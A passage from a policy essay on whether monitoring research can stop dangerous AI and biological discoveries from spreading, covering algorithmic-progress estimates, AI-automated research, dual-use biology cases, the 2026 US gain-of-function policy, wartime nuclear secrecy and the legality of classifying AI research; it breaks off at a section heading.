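The 3-fold rate is from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The 6-fold rate is from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on a common scale. The 60-fold rate is the top of the 16- to 60-fold range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that favours strict limits on AI development and employs Barnett. Its estimate follows the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from training after pretraining.

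These rates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's is a rate of catching up, which suits a group that wants to match Grok 4. It is a poor guide to building something new, because the group would have no finished model to learn from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that much of the progress may come from better data, in which case a group that learned a clever algorithm would still lack important data.

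Scale dependence is another reason for doubt, because all these rates come from a period when budgets were growing fast. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading this can be with a series of transformers that grow larger each year, each with a modification that makes it twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The series appears to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of 2. A group that already uses transformers and cannot buy more chips might wait years for a gain that the published rates seem to imply.

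Such a group would still benefit from an insight. Its 10²⁴ operations are nearly 80 times the 2023 budget in Gundlach's calculation, so it is small only compared with the largest builders. An insight that scaled as the transformer did would be worth almost six times as much at Grok 4's budget as at the group's. At the 3-fold rate, that disadvantage sets the group back about a year and a half. The group's more serious problem is that insights as large as the transformer are rare.

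Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence needs. Grok 4 is not a superintelligence, and matching it would only bring the group to where a large company stood in 2025. On the evidence so far, the first premise is false for AI at present, since knowing the best published methods does not let a small group build the best models. It could become true, perhaps without much warning. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when governments are about to lose the ability to restrain AI.

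### When AI systems do the research

The calculation so far assumes that people find the insights. If AI systems can find them instead, AI progress might speed up greatly even without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this acceleration would become self-sustaining, continuing with no growth in human labour or computation.

Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and multiplies three quantities:

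1. The first is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. From past growth rates, they take this to be about one for one.
2. The second is how much one extra point on the index adds to research effort, which is the unknown.
3. The third is how much better algorithms raise the index. They estimate about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

Progress sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each index point has to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain would add only 9 percent per point. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining,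 though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The calculation assumes a 3-fold gain each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of 10-fold. If research effort grew no faster than they assume, the higher rate would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the fourfold figure would exceed it. But technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported smaller productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling would be only about 4 percent a point, below either threshold.

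There are other signs that AI systems are becoming useful researchers. Anthropic compared the choices of human researchers with those of its models at decision points in AI research. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model chose better than the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and heavy use of a tool is only indirect evidence that it produces discoveries.

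Ideas need testing, which is the main reason to expect a slower pace. By one estimate, experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, and the final training of its products took 10 percent. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme form of scale dependence by setting capability equal to min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation available for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing to capability until more chips arrive. They also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so it might quickly speed up existing programs but still be slow to find something as important as the transformer.

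Automated research would help large companies first, because they have both the models and the chips for experiments. But a small group might not have to train its own AI researcher. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a few, so a group with a copy could run it on its own hardware. The group's progress would depend on whether the important insights show up in small experiments, as about half of those in Barnett's catalogue did, or only at a scale the group cannot reach. Monitoring scientists might also miss important discoveries once AI systems could do the research, and Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective.

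## Recognizing a dangerous idea early

A monitoring body can keep a discovery from spreading only if somebody sees that it is dangerous while few people know about it. The second premise of the case for monitoring is that somebody will. How plausible this is depends on the kind of discovery. A method that makes a deadly virus spread more easily is dangerous in itself, and a competent biologist can see the danger from its description. Other results are dangerous only in combination with other results, so a reader has to know what else exists or soon will to see the danger. Results whose harmful use nobody has yet imagined are the hardest to catch, because nobody knows what to look for in the text.

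### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but every known organism uses the same set to build its proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. In December 2024, Adamala, Agarwala and 36 other scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria should not be created. Immune systems identify microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably not attack a mirror bacterium. Nobody can build one yet, and the group thought that doing so would take at least a decade and a great deal of money.

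This warning came very early and required no new experiment. In a 299-page technical report, the group reasoned from what immunologists and ecologists already knew. But much of that knowledge was old. In 2010, *Wired* magazine raised the possibility of a catastrophe, and some of the 38, including Adamala, had themselves worked towards a mirror cell before they dropped the goal. Specialists from several fields had to examine the question together before they concluded that a mirror bacterium could probably find enough to eat. The reassuring assumption had been that it would starve because the food around it would have the wrong handedness. A reviewer of a single grant proposal might have raised the alarm years earlier, but only by doubting an assumption outside their own field.

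This case was also easy because no company had a product to protect and nobody could act on the warning for years, so the group could publish it without much fear of helping an attacker. Researchers still disagree about which steps towards a whole mirror-image cell to give up, because mirror-image molecules are promising as drugs.

### The H5N1 ferret studies

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether that could change. Each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This was dual-use research, which has a good purpose but produces results that could also cause serious harm.

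The danger was foreseeable because the experiments were about transmissibility from the start. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects but did not refer them to its biosecurity advisory board until autumn 2011, when the manuscripts were ready. In December the board recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing confidential briefings, it supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

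The experiments had not changed between December and March, but the board had three reasons to reconsider its judgment. Fouchier's revised text made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot a dangerous strain in poultry. The third reason, that there was no practical way to give the full papers only to people with a good reason to read them, concerned containment rather than how dangerous the result was. The two reasons that did concern the danger persuaded only two-thirds of the board in Fouchier's case. Experts immediately recognized the kind of danger but could not agree on how great it was. A monitoring body has to judge both, because almost any experiment on a deadly virus could conceivably help someone do harm.

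### Mousepox

Plagues of mice periodically overrun Australian farms. Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra hoped to control them with an altered mousepox virus that would make mice infertile. In 2001 they reported in the *Journal of Virology* that the altered virus had unintentionally killed mice of a strain that normally resists mousepox, as well as about half of the mice they had vaccinated.

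The mousepox result was no threat by itself because mousepox does not infect people. The worry was that a similar change might help a related human virus overcome vaccination. The seriousness of that risk depends on what else an attacker can get. Governments kept the worst of the related viruses under tight guard in 2001, but cheaper DNA synthesis has since weakened that protection. A result can therefore become more dangerous long after publication, when reviewers are no longer looking at it.

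Later in 2001, two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, published a comment titled *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*, which cited earlier findings about how the immune system fights such infections. They may be right, but the relevant papers are much easier to pick out after the accident than before it. An immunologist who specialised in poxviruses might have objected to the research proposal, but the funders of a pest-control project had no obvious reason to consult one.

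### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need*, posted online by Google researchers and collaborators in June 2017, introduced the transformer. Most of the researchers were working on machine translation, and their main evidence for the transformer was a score of 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, about two points better than the previous best, after three and a half days of training. They hoped to apply the method to images, audio and video as well.

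A careful reviewer could have seen that the method was fast, simple and likely to be popular. But the paper contained no evidence that the method's advantage would keep growing with scale, which Gundlach and colleagues established only years later. It also contained no evidence that a model trained to predict enough text would learn to write programs and answer chemistry questions, or that companies would spend billions to find out. The reviewer would have had to foresee all of this to see that the method might be dangerous.

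The transformer paper was also one of nearly 700 that the NeurIPS conference accepted that year. A reviewer alarmed by its modest improvement in translation would have had to be alarmed by dozens of other papers, most of which led to little. Barnett compiled his catalogue of innovations by working backwards from successful models, which cannot be done on the day a paper appears. The first prominent alarm came in February 2019, some 20 months after the transformer paper, when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Even then, the company was worried mainly about misuses such as fake news and spam.

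The second premise therefore looks fairly strong for biological results that are dangerous in themselves, but weak for AI. If the next equally important AI insight also first appears as a small improvement on a dull test, experts will probably miss it. They might do better now that they know how much scale can improve a model, and a developer who tests an idea at several sizes may notice that its advantage grows with scale. But the first people to notice would usually work for the company that stood to gain from the idea.

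### Lists of agents and lists of outcomes

Reviewers need a definition of what to look for. It can be a list of agents, meaning particular pathogens and toxins, so that anyone can quickly tell whether a project is covered. It can also be a list of outcomes, such as making a virus more transmissible, that applies to any organism.

The best-known list of outcomes comes from *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink Report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led the US National Research Council committee that wrote it. The report named seven kinds of experiment that deserve special review. From 2012, US policy applied a similar list, but only to work with 15 agents and toxins. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House released in July, removes that restriction. Cobb's summary for the biology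 federation FASEB, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

The new policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one or more of seven ways. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a virologist's essay for a group that campaigns against risky experiments, welcomes the policy and traces most of the seven to the Fink Report. A comparison bears him out:

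| Fink Report, 2004 | US policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Makes a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhances the harmful consequences of an agent |
| Makes a vaccine ineffective | Disrupts immunity or the effect of immunization |
| Confers resistance to drugs; helps an agent evade detection (two entries) | Confers resistance to drugs or other treatments, or helps an agent evade detection (one entry) |
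| Makes a pathogen more transmissible | Increases stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
| Alters the range of hosts | Alters the range of hosts or the tissues infected |
| Enables the weaponization of an agent or toxin | No separate entry |
| No entry | Makes a host population more susceptible |
| No entry | Creates or reconstitutes an eradicated or extinct agent |

Research that produces one of these outcomes is banned only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines as substantial harm to areas such as public health, farming or the economy. Under the definition, such harm could include an information hazard, so a reviewer may object to what an experiment would teach people as well as to what might escape from the laboratory.

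Lists of outcomes cover more of the historical cases than lists of agents do. Both kinds cover the H5N1 work, because bird flu was among the 15 agents. Mousepox and horsepox were not. Under the new policy, the mousepox result would count as disrupting immunity, and horsepox would count as reconstituting an extinct agent. The US policy would not have stopped the horsepox team, though, because it worked in Canada with private money. No list of existing agents can include mirror bacteria, but the new policy includes the creation of mirror organisms, in a footnote, under enhancing harmful consequences.

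That footnote appeared a year and a half after scientists had warned of the danger. A list of outcomes is more general than a list of agents, but it too includes only harms that people have already imagined. Neither list in the table includes a better way of translating German.

The policy also depends on predictions. Research counts as merely "potential" gain-of-function work if relevant experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it can receive money after an independent federal body has reviewed it. The definition excludes experiments whose outcome experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely. The mousepox experiment would have been excluded based on what the Canberra team expected, but Müllbacher and Lobigs might have sent it to review.

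The policy has a second safeguard for such surprises. Researchers must keep evaluating their work, and if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule would have given officials a chance to consider the mousepox result before publication. But the researchers would already have known the result, and the rule works only if researchers recognize the danger of what they have found. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that a project raises no concern. A project whose danger nobody has noticed would be covered by one of those declarations, so it has at most about a one-in-four chance of a second look at this stage.

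### Designs on a computer

The policy treats purely computational biology more leniently. Scientists may use federal money to develop models and software, and even design new forms of biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes making the designed organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this leniency with recent warnings that AI could lower the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project.

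Exempting computational design from review until somebody proposes to build the organism is reasonable if building it still takes rare skill and equipment. Most biological software has many harmless uses, and a ban on computational design would affect much of modern medicine. The exemption is harder to defend when a skilled laboratory elsewhere could follow the design. Publishing it could spread dangerous knowledge before any American scientist had applied for funding to make the organism, and the duty to review research before funding would not apply.

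### Objections and delays

Scientists who object to the policy say its categories are too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a statement by the American Society for Microbiology that shutting down these areas of research would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The objection has some merit because virologists often alter a virus's host range or resistance to learn how it works. Much therefore depends on how reviewers judge the societal consequences.

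Reactions to the 2024 dual-use policy suggest that institutions will judge the same research differently. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analysed a two-day workshop in October 2024 at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the policy. Participants supported its aims but found key terms undefined, and some said that the people responsible for it "literally don't know how to apply this". They expected two institutions with the same rules to reach different answers. President Trump rescinded the policy by executive order in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect.

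*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, says the new policy replaces several subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". That seems optimistic, because the new policy drops the list of agents, which was the easiest part of the old test, and phrases such as "non-trivial likelihood" leave room for the same disagreements. A scientist who fails to recognize and report unexpected gain-of-function results can lose federal funding for up to five years, so cautious scientists may report trivial cases or leave the field.

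Privately funded work is the largest gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that there is no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and that federal policy generally does not cover private research, except work with certain regulated pathogens and toxins. Under the new policy, institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report their privately funded gain-of-function work, but companies without such funding are only encouraged to follow similar procedures.

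Nobody can yet say how well the seven outcomes work in practice. Agencies had until 17 November 2026, 120 days after the policy's formal date, to issue guidance to institutions. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that research it had already flagged would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies.

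### What journals catch

Editors are among the last people who can stop a result from spreading, but they rarely do. In 2002 the American Society for Microbiology's journals received about 14,000 manuscripts. Editors gave extra screening to roughly 300 that dealt with listed pathogens and sent two of those to the society's publications board. Such a screen would have missed the mousepox paper, which one of the society's journals had published the year before.

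Most journals have had no screen for dangerous research. Resnik, Barner and Dinse (2011) surveyed 400 journals for *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals* and received 155 replies. Only 7.7 percent of the journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use research, and 5.8 percent had reviewed such research in the previous five years. These figures are old, and publishers seldom release new ones. The low rate of review could mean that dangerous manuscripts are rare or that editors fail to notice them.

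The July 2026 policy suggests that journals consider special procedures for potential gain-of-function papers, but leaves the decision to them. Authors need to describe their precautions in the cover letter only if a journal asks. Even a strict journal's review may come too late, since scientists often post manuscripts online before any editor has read them. The transformer paper, for example, had been public for six months by the time of the conference.

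### The reviewer's dilemma

Reviewers have to understand a hazard to judge it, so each review gives dangerous knowledge to more people. The best judges are specialists in the same field, who could also make the most use of a missing piece of information.

Under the July 2026 policy, the number of people who know about a dangerous idea can grow quickly. A university's review body has at least five expert members, and the government encourages universities to include local residents. Officials at the funding agency also read the proposal. The federal review body draws on 13 named fields, from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics, and intelligence agencies may contribute to its assessments. If 30 people learn of an idea and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent, compared with about 5 percent for five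 people.

Confidentiality agreements can reduce the risk, and the policy recommends them. Reviewing a proposal also reveals less than reviewing a finished manuscript, because the reviewer learns the idea but not the results. However, early reviewers have to predict what an experiment will show, and they would probably have failed to do so with mousepox. Involving only a few people also has a drawback, since mirror life became recognizable as a danger only when people from several fields compared notes.

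### Research in bulk

AI systems have begun to produce research faster than people can read it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A reviewer who spent one working day on each manuscript would need almost three years.

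Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but not what it could be used for. People have been badly wrong about the uses of mathematics. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory, but since the 1970s it has been a basis of encryption for military and commercial messages. Most of the 722 results are surely harmless, but a method for breaking a widely used code could look like just another technical result about prime numbers to a reader from another field.

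AI systems could do some of the reading, but there is little public evidence on how well they recognize dangerous research. Testing them on famous cases would be misleading, because the training data of current models includes accounts of the mousepox controversy and the transformer's later impact. A fairer test would be to take a model trained only on text from before June 2017, give it that year's conference papers and ask it to predict which one would matter most. If dangerous papers are rare, even a good screening system would raise many false alarms, and people would have to check each alarm.

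A bulk release also removes a safeguard that existing rules rely on. The July 2026 policy has the lead scientist judge first whether a project is dangerous, on the assumption that this person understands the work best. When a model writes hundreds of papers, there may be no such person, and a result can reach the public before anyone understands it.

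## Secrecy, classification and publication review

Once somebody has recognized a dangerous idea, the problem is to keep it from spreading. The third premise of the case for monitoring is that watching research and communication can do this. Scientists and governments have been trying since the 1930s, and the best-documented attempts are American. They have relied mainly on four tools:

| Tool | What triggers it | Whom it binds |
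|---|---|---|
| Voluntary withholding | A scientist or editor decides that a result is dangerous | Only those who agree to take part |
| Born-secret classification | The subject, such as the design of nuclear weapons | In the government's view everybody, including people who have never seen an official document |
| Patent secrecy order | A patent application whose publication a defence agency thinks would harm national security | The inventor and others who know of the order |
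| Export control of technical knowledge | Passing listed technical information to a foreign country or a foreign citizen | Anyone under US jurisdiction who has the information, with broad exceptions for published research |

None of these can stop a physicist in another country from having the same idea.

### Szilard's pact

By early 1939 physicists knew that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, the chain reaction that Szilard had imagined in 1933 might work. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French team, that such results might have to stay private, and promised to cable if others agreed. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the French received no cable for weeks, assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March published their finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

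Szilard kept trying and came close to an agreement. Under the plan, journals would record the date a paper arrived, so that its author got credit, but delay printing it. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr supported the plan, though Bohr doubted it would work. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments in New York, had answered Szilard's first proposal with "Nuts!" but was willing to go along with a majority.

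Joliot refused to join the pact, and his refusal alone was enough to make everyone else's silence pointless. He disliked secrecy in principle, feared that rivals would publish first, and doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. An American press release had also wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had beaten him to the discovery. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

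A second attempt went better because the war had changed people's minds. The official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee in April 1940. That summer, as France fell, journal editors agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and held the rest, without any government order. This is the best example of scientists censoring themselves, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the field was small, its papers went through a few journals, and most of its members feared the same enemy.

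Even so, one important paper was published in June 1940, because the two Berkeley physicists who wrote it had not seen its connection to fission. They reported making neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. Louis Turner at Princeton had predicted that further steps would produce plutonium, then unnamed, and that its nuclei could also be split. At Szilard's request, he was already holding back a paper about this, though he had not realized that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. After Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that winter, the details stayed unpublished until the end of the war, as the physicist Jeremy Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*.

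### The graphite result

The most famous withheld result concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilard's side and the result stayed secret.

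In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. German physicists turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it. The American figure for carbon's neutron absorption was unpublished, and Weart thinks that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reanalyses the wartime measurements with modern data and gives good reasons to doubt this. A German physicist had calculated that a chain reaction would be impossible if carbon's absorption exceeded 7.8 millibarns. Bothe arrived at 7.5 for pure carbon, give or take 1. The modern value is about 3.2, so he was wrong about carbon. But the graphite he tested did absorb 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite developed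 for the first American reactor.

The difference was largely due to boron, a strong absorber of neutrons. American manufacturers had found an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had nothing comparable, and its steelworks badly needed the coke it did have. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's sample had contained boron, but it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

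Fermi's secret figure was 3.0 millibarns, which Werner Heisenberg had already predicted from theory. Publishing it would have given German physicists a reason to distrust Bothe's result and look for impurities sooner, but it would not have given them cleaner coke. The episode is therefore weak evidence that secrecy can stop a determined state, though people still cite it to argue for classifying AI research.

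Secrecy also did not stop the two sides from doing the same work. In January 1941, within two weeks of each other, Fermi and Bothe both burned graphite to measure the impurities in the ash and found less absorption than they had expected. Szilard in New York and Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen independently suggested that boron was escaping as the graphite burned.

### What Flerov noticed

Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. When he later looked through American journals, he found no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

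Breit's committee kept American physicists' findings out of print, but the lack of papers revealed that the findings were worth hiding. This was an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since a rival learned from it where to look. A censor can reduce this problem by allowing dull papers on the same subject to be published, but this requires someone to write them.

It is unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still had to check everything, find uranium and build an industry. Their first test came in August 1949, four years after the crash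 programme began, which was about as long as the Manhattan Project had taken without a description to copy.

### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

After the war the United States replaced voluntary silence with law. Ordinarily, government information is classified only when an official decides it should be secret. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and its replacement of 1954, all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or about the production of fissile material, is "restricted data" from the moment it exists until officials release it. Lawyers call such information born secret, and the government holds that the rule applies even to an idea that a private citizen works out at home.

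In 1978 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with a degree in economics and little scientific training, set out to learn how a hydrogen bomb works. He read encyclopaedia articles and other public sources, toured weapons plants with official permission and interviewed people who knew the subject. He saw no classified documents, but he arrived at the basic design by piecing together hints from these sources. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article in 1979 to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons.

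The government went to court in March, and Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. This was a prior restraint, a legal order that forbids speech before it is published, which American courts almost never allow. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anybody build one at home. He chose to risk damaging free speech by wrongly silencing the magazine rather than risk contributing to a nuclear war.

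The judge's order against publication lasted about six months. People across the country had learned from the lawsuit that the secret could be found in public sources, and some went looking for it. A researcher for the defence found a report with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied the bomb as a hobby, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

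The case left the law unsettled, because Warren's ruling does not bind other judges and no other court has squarely decided whether born secrecy is constitutional. Although the government had stopped the magazine from publishing, it could not stop everyone who now wanted to repeat Morland's work.

### The fight over cryptography

Cryptography, the study of codes, has many more civilian uses than the narrow subject covered by born secrecy. Governments did most of the work in the field until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish methods that banks and businesses could use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, worried that foreign governments would use them too.

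Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows defence agencies the applications that might concern them. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the office can renew it for as long as the agency wants. Inventors who comply can claim compensation, while those who disobey can lose their patent rights and go to prison for up to two years. The Act covers both private and government-funded inventions, and about 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Szilard had used a British forerunner of this system in the 1930s, when he patented the chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

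In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act for an encryption device. The university protested, and officials withdrew the order within months. The Act was poorly suited to controlling academic research because it applies only to people who seek patents, and most researchers publish papers instead.

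The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group with the agency's encouragement, and in 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, but the system did not bind foreigners or those who declined. Unlike the physicists of 1940, many cryptographers thought the public needed their work to protect itself.

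Export control gave the government more power. The rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to send it abroad. Under such rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign student in an American laboratory can also count as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper and the source code, the version of a program that people can read. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

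A district court decided that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but did not rule on object code, the version that only a machine reads. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the Supreme Court never considered the question. Bernstein won in practice, but his case, like that of *The Progressive*, set no binding precedent.

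### Could the United States classify AI research?

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American courts would treat a law that classified dangerous AI research. Scher works at MIRI, and both regard classification as sound policy, which makes their doubts about its legality more credible.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech probably doesn't cover a model's weights (the billions of numbers it learns in training), because people don't use them to communicate with each other. It probably does cover training algorithms, because people write, read and argue about them. Protection is strongest for academic research and may be weaker for a company's research. An algorithmic insight that would fit into a short paper is therefore close to the core of what the Constitution protects.

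Classifying such a paper would not stop its publication unless the government enforced the classification. It could prosecute people after they published, but the idea would already be public, and a trial might reveal even more. The only remaining option would be a court order blocking publication in advance, which Mark and Scher call a "classic prior restraint". Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional.

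To get one, they argue, the government would have to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The phrase comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote it in a separate opinion, but Warren applied it to the hydrogen bomb. The traditional example of speech that a government may stop is the sailing date of a troopship in wartime, because an enemy who reads it can sink the ship that week.

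An AI paper would meet these conditions unevenly:

- **Irreparable** is the easiest to satisfy. Nobody can withdraw an idea, and the loss of control over a superintelligence might be permanent.
- **Direct** is harder, because several things usually have to happen between the paper and the disaster. Somebody has to obtain the chips, train a model and either misuse it or lose control of it.
- **Immediate** is hardest. More than five years passed between the transformer paper and the release of ChatGPT.

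Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. Judges in nuclear cases knew what a bomb had done to Hiroshima, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of the harm AI could do. Evidence that AI systems can do serious damage would help the government justify a restraint, but only if it could connect that damage to the paper it wanted to suppress.

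A defender of classification could use Warren's reasoning to argue that a small chance of extinction outweighs a delay in publishing one paper, but the same argument applies equally to any paper that somebody can link to extinction. A judge who could not rank such claims would have to accept nearly all of them or demand evidence, and the test exists to make the government produce evidence.

A speculative AI risk therefore could not meet the standard, but a demonstrated one might. Suppose a government laboratory showed that a new algorithm let anyone train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip, the extreme case that Barnett describes. The harm could follow within days of publication and would need no further discovery. The legal test thus resembles the first premise of the case for monitoring, because the government could lawfully suppress an insight once it could prove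 that the insight was enough to make the harm possible. But proving this takes experiments, and other laboratories might have the idea too by the time they were finished.

A born-secret rule for AI would avoid the need to judge each paper before restricting it, but it would have to define the forbidden subject. This is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because only a few laboratories design nuclear weapons, while "ways to train AI with less computation" describes a large part of computer science. A law that named a narrower line of research would avoid this problem, but foreign competitors would learn from it which line to pursue, much as Flerov did from the journals' silence. An international ban on AI research, such as the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would face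 the same test in American courts, since a treaty cannot override the First Amendment.

The government could more easily restrict the release of finished models. Mark and Scher think it could require companies to get a licence before releasing one, if the rules are clear, decisions are quick, a court can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. Courts have also accepted less certain harms as grounds for laws that restrict help to particular people. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. These precedents support controls on who gets a dangerous model much more than they support stopping a scientist from describing an algorithm to the public.

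### How long secrets have lasted

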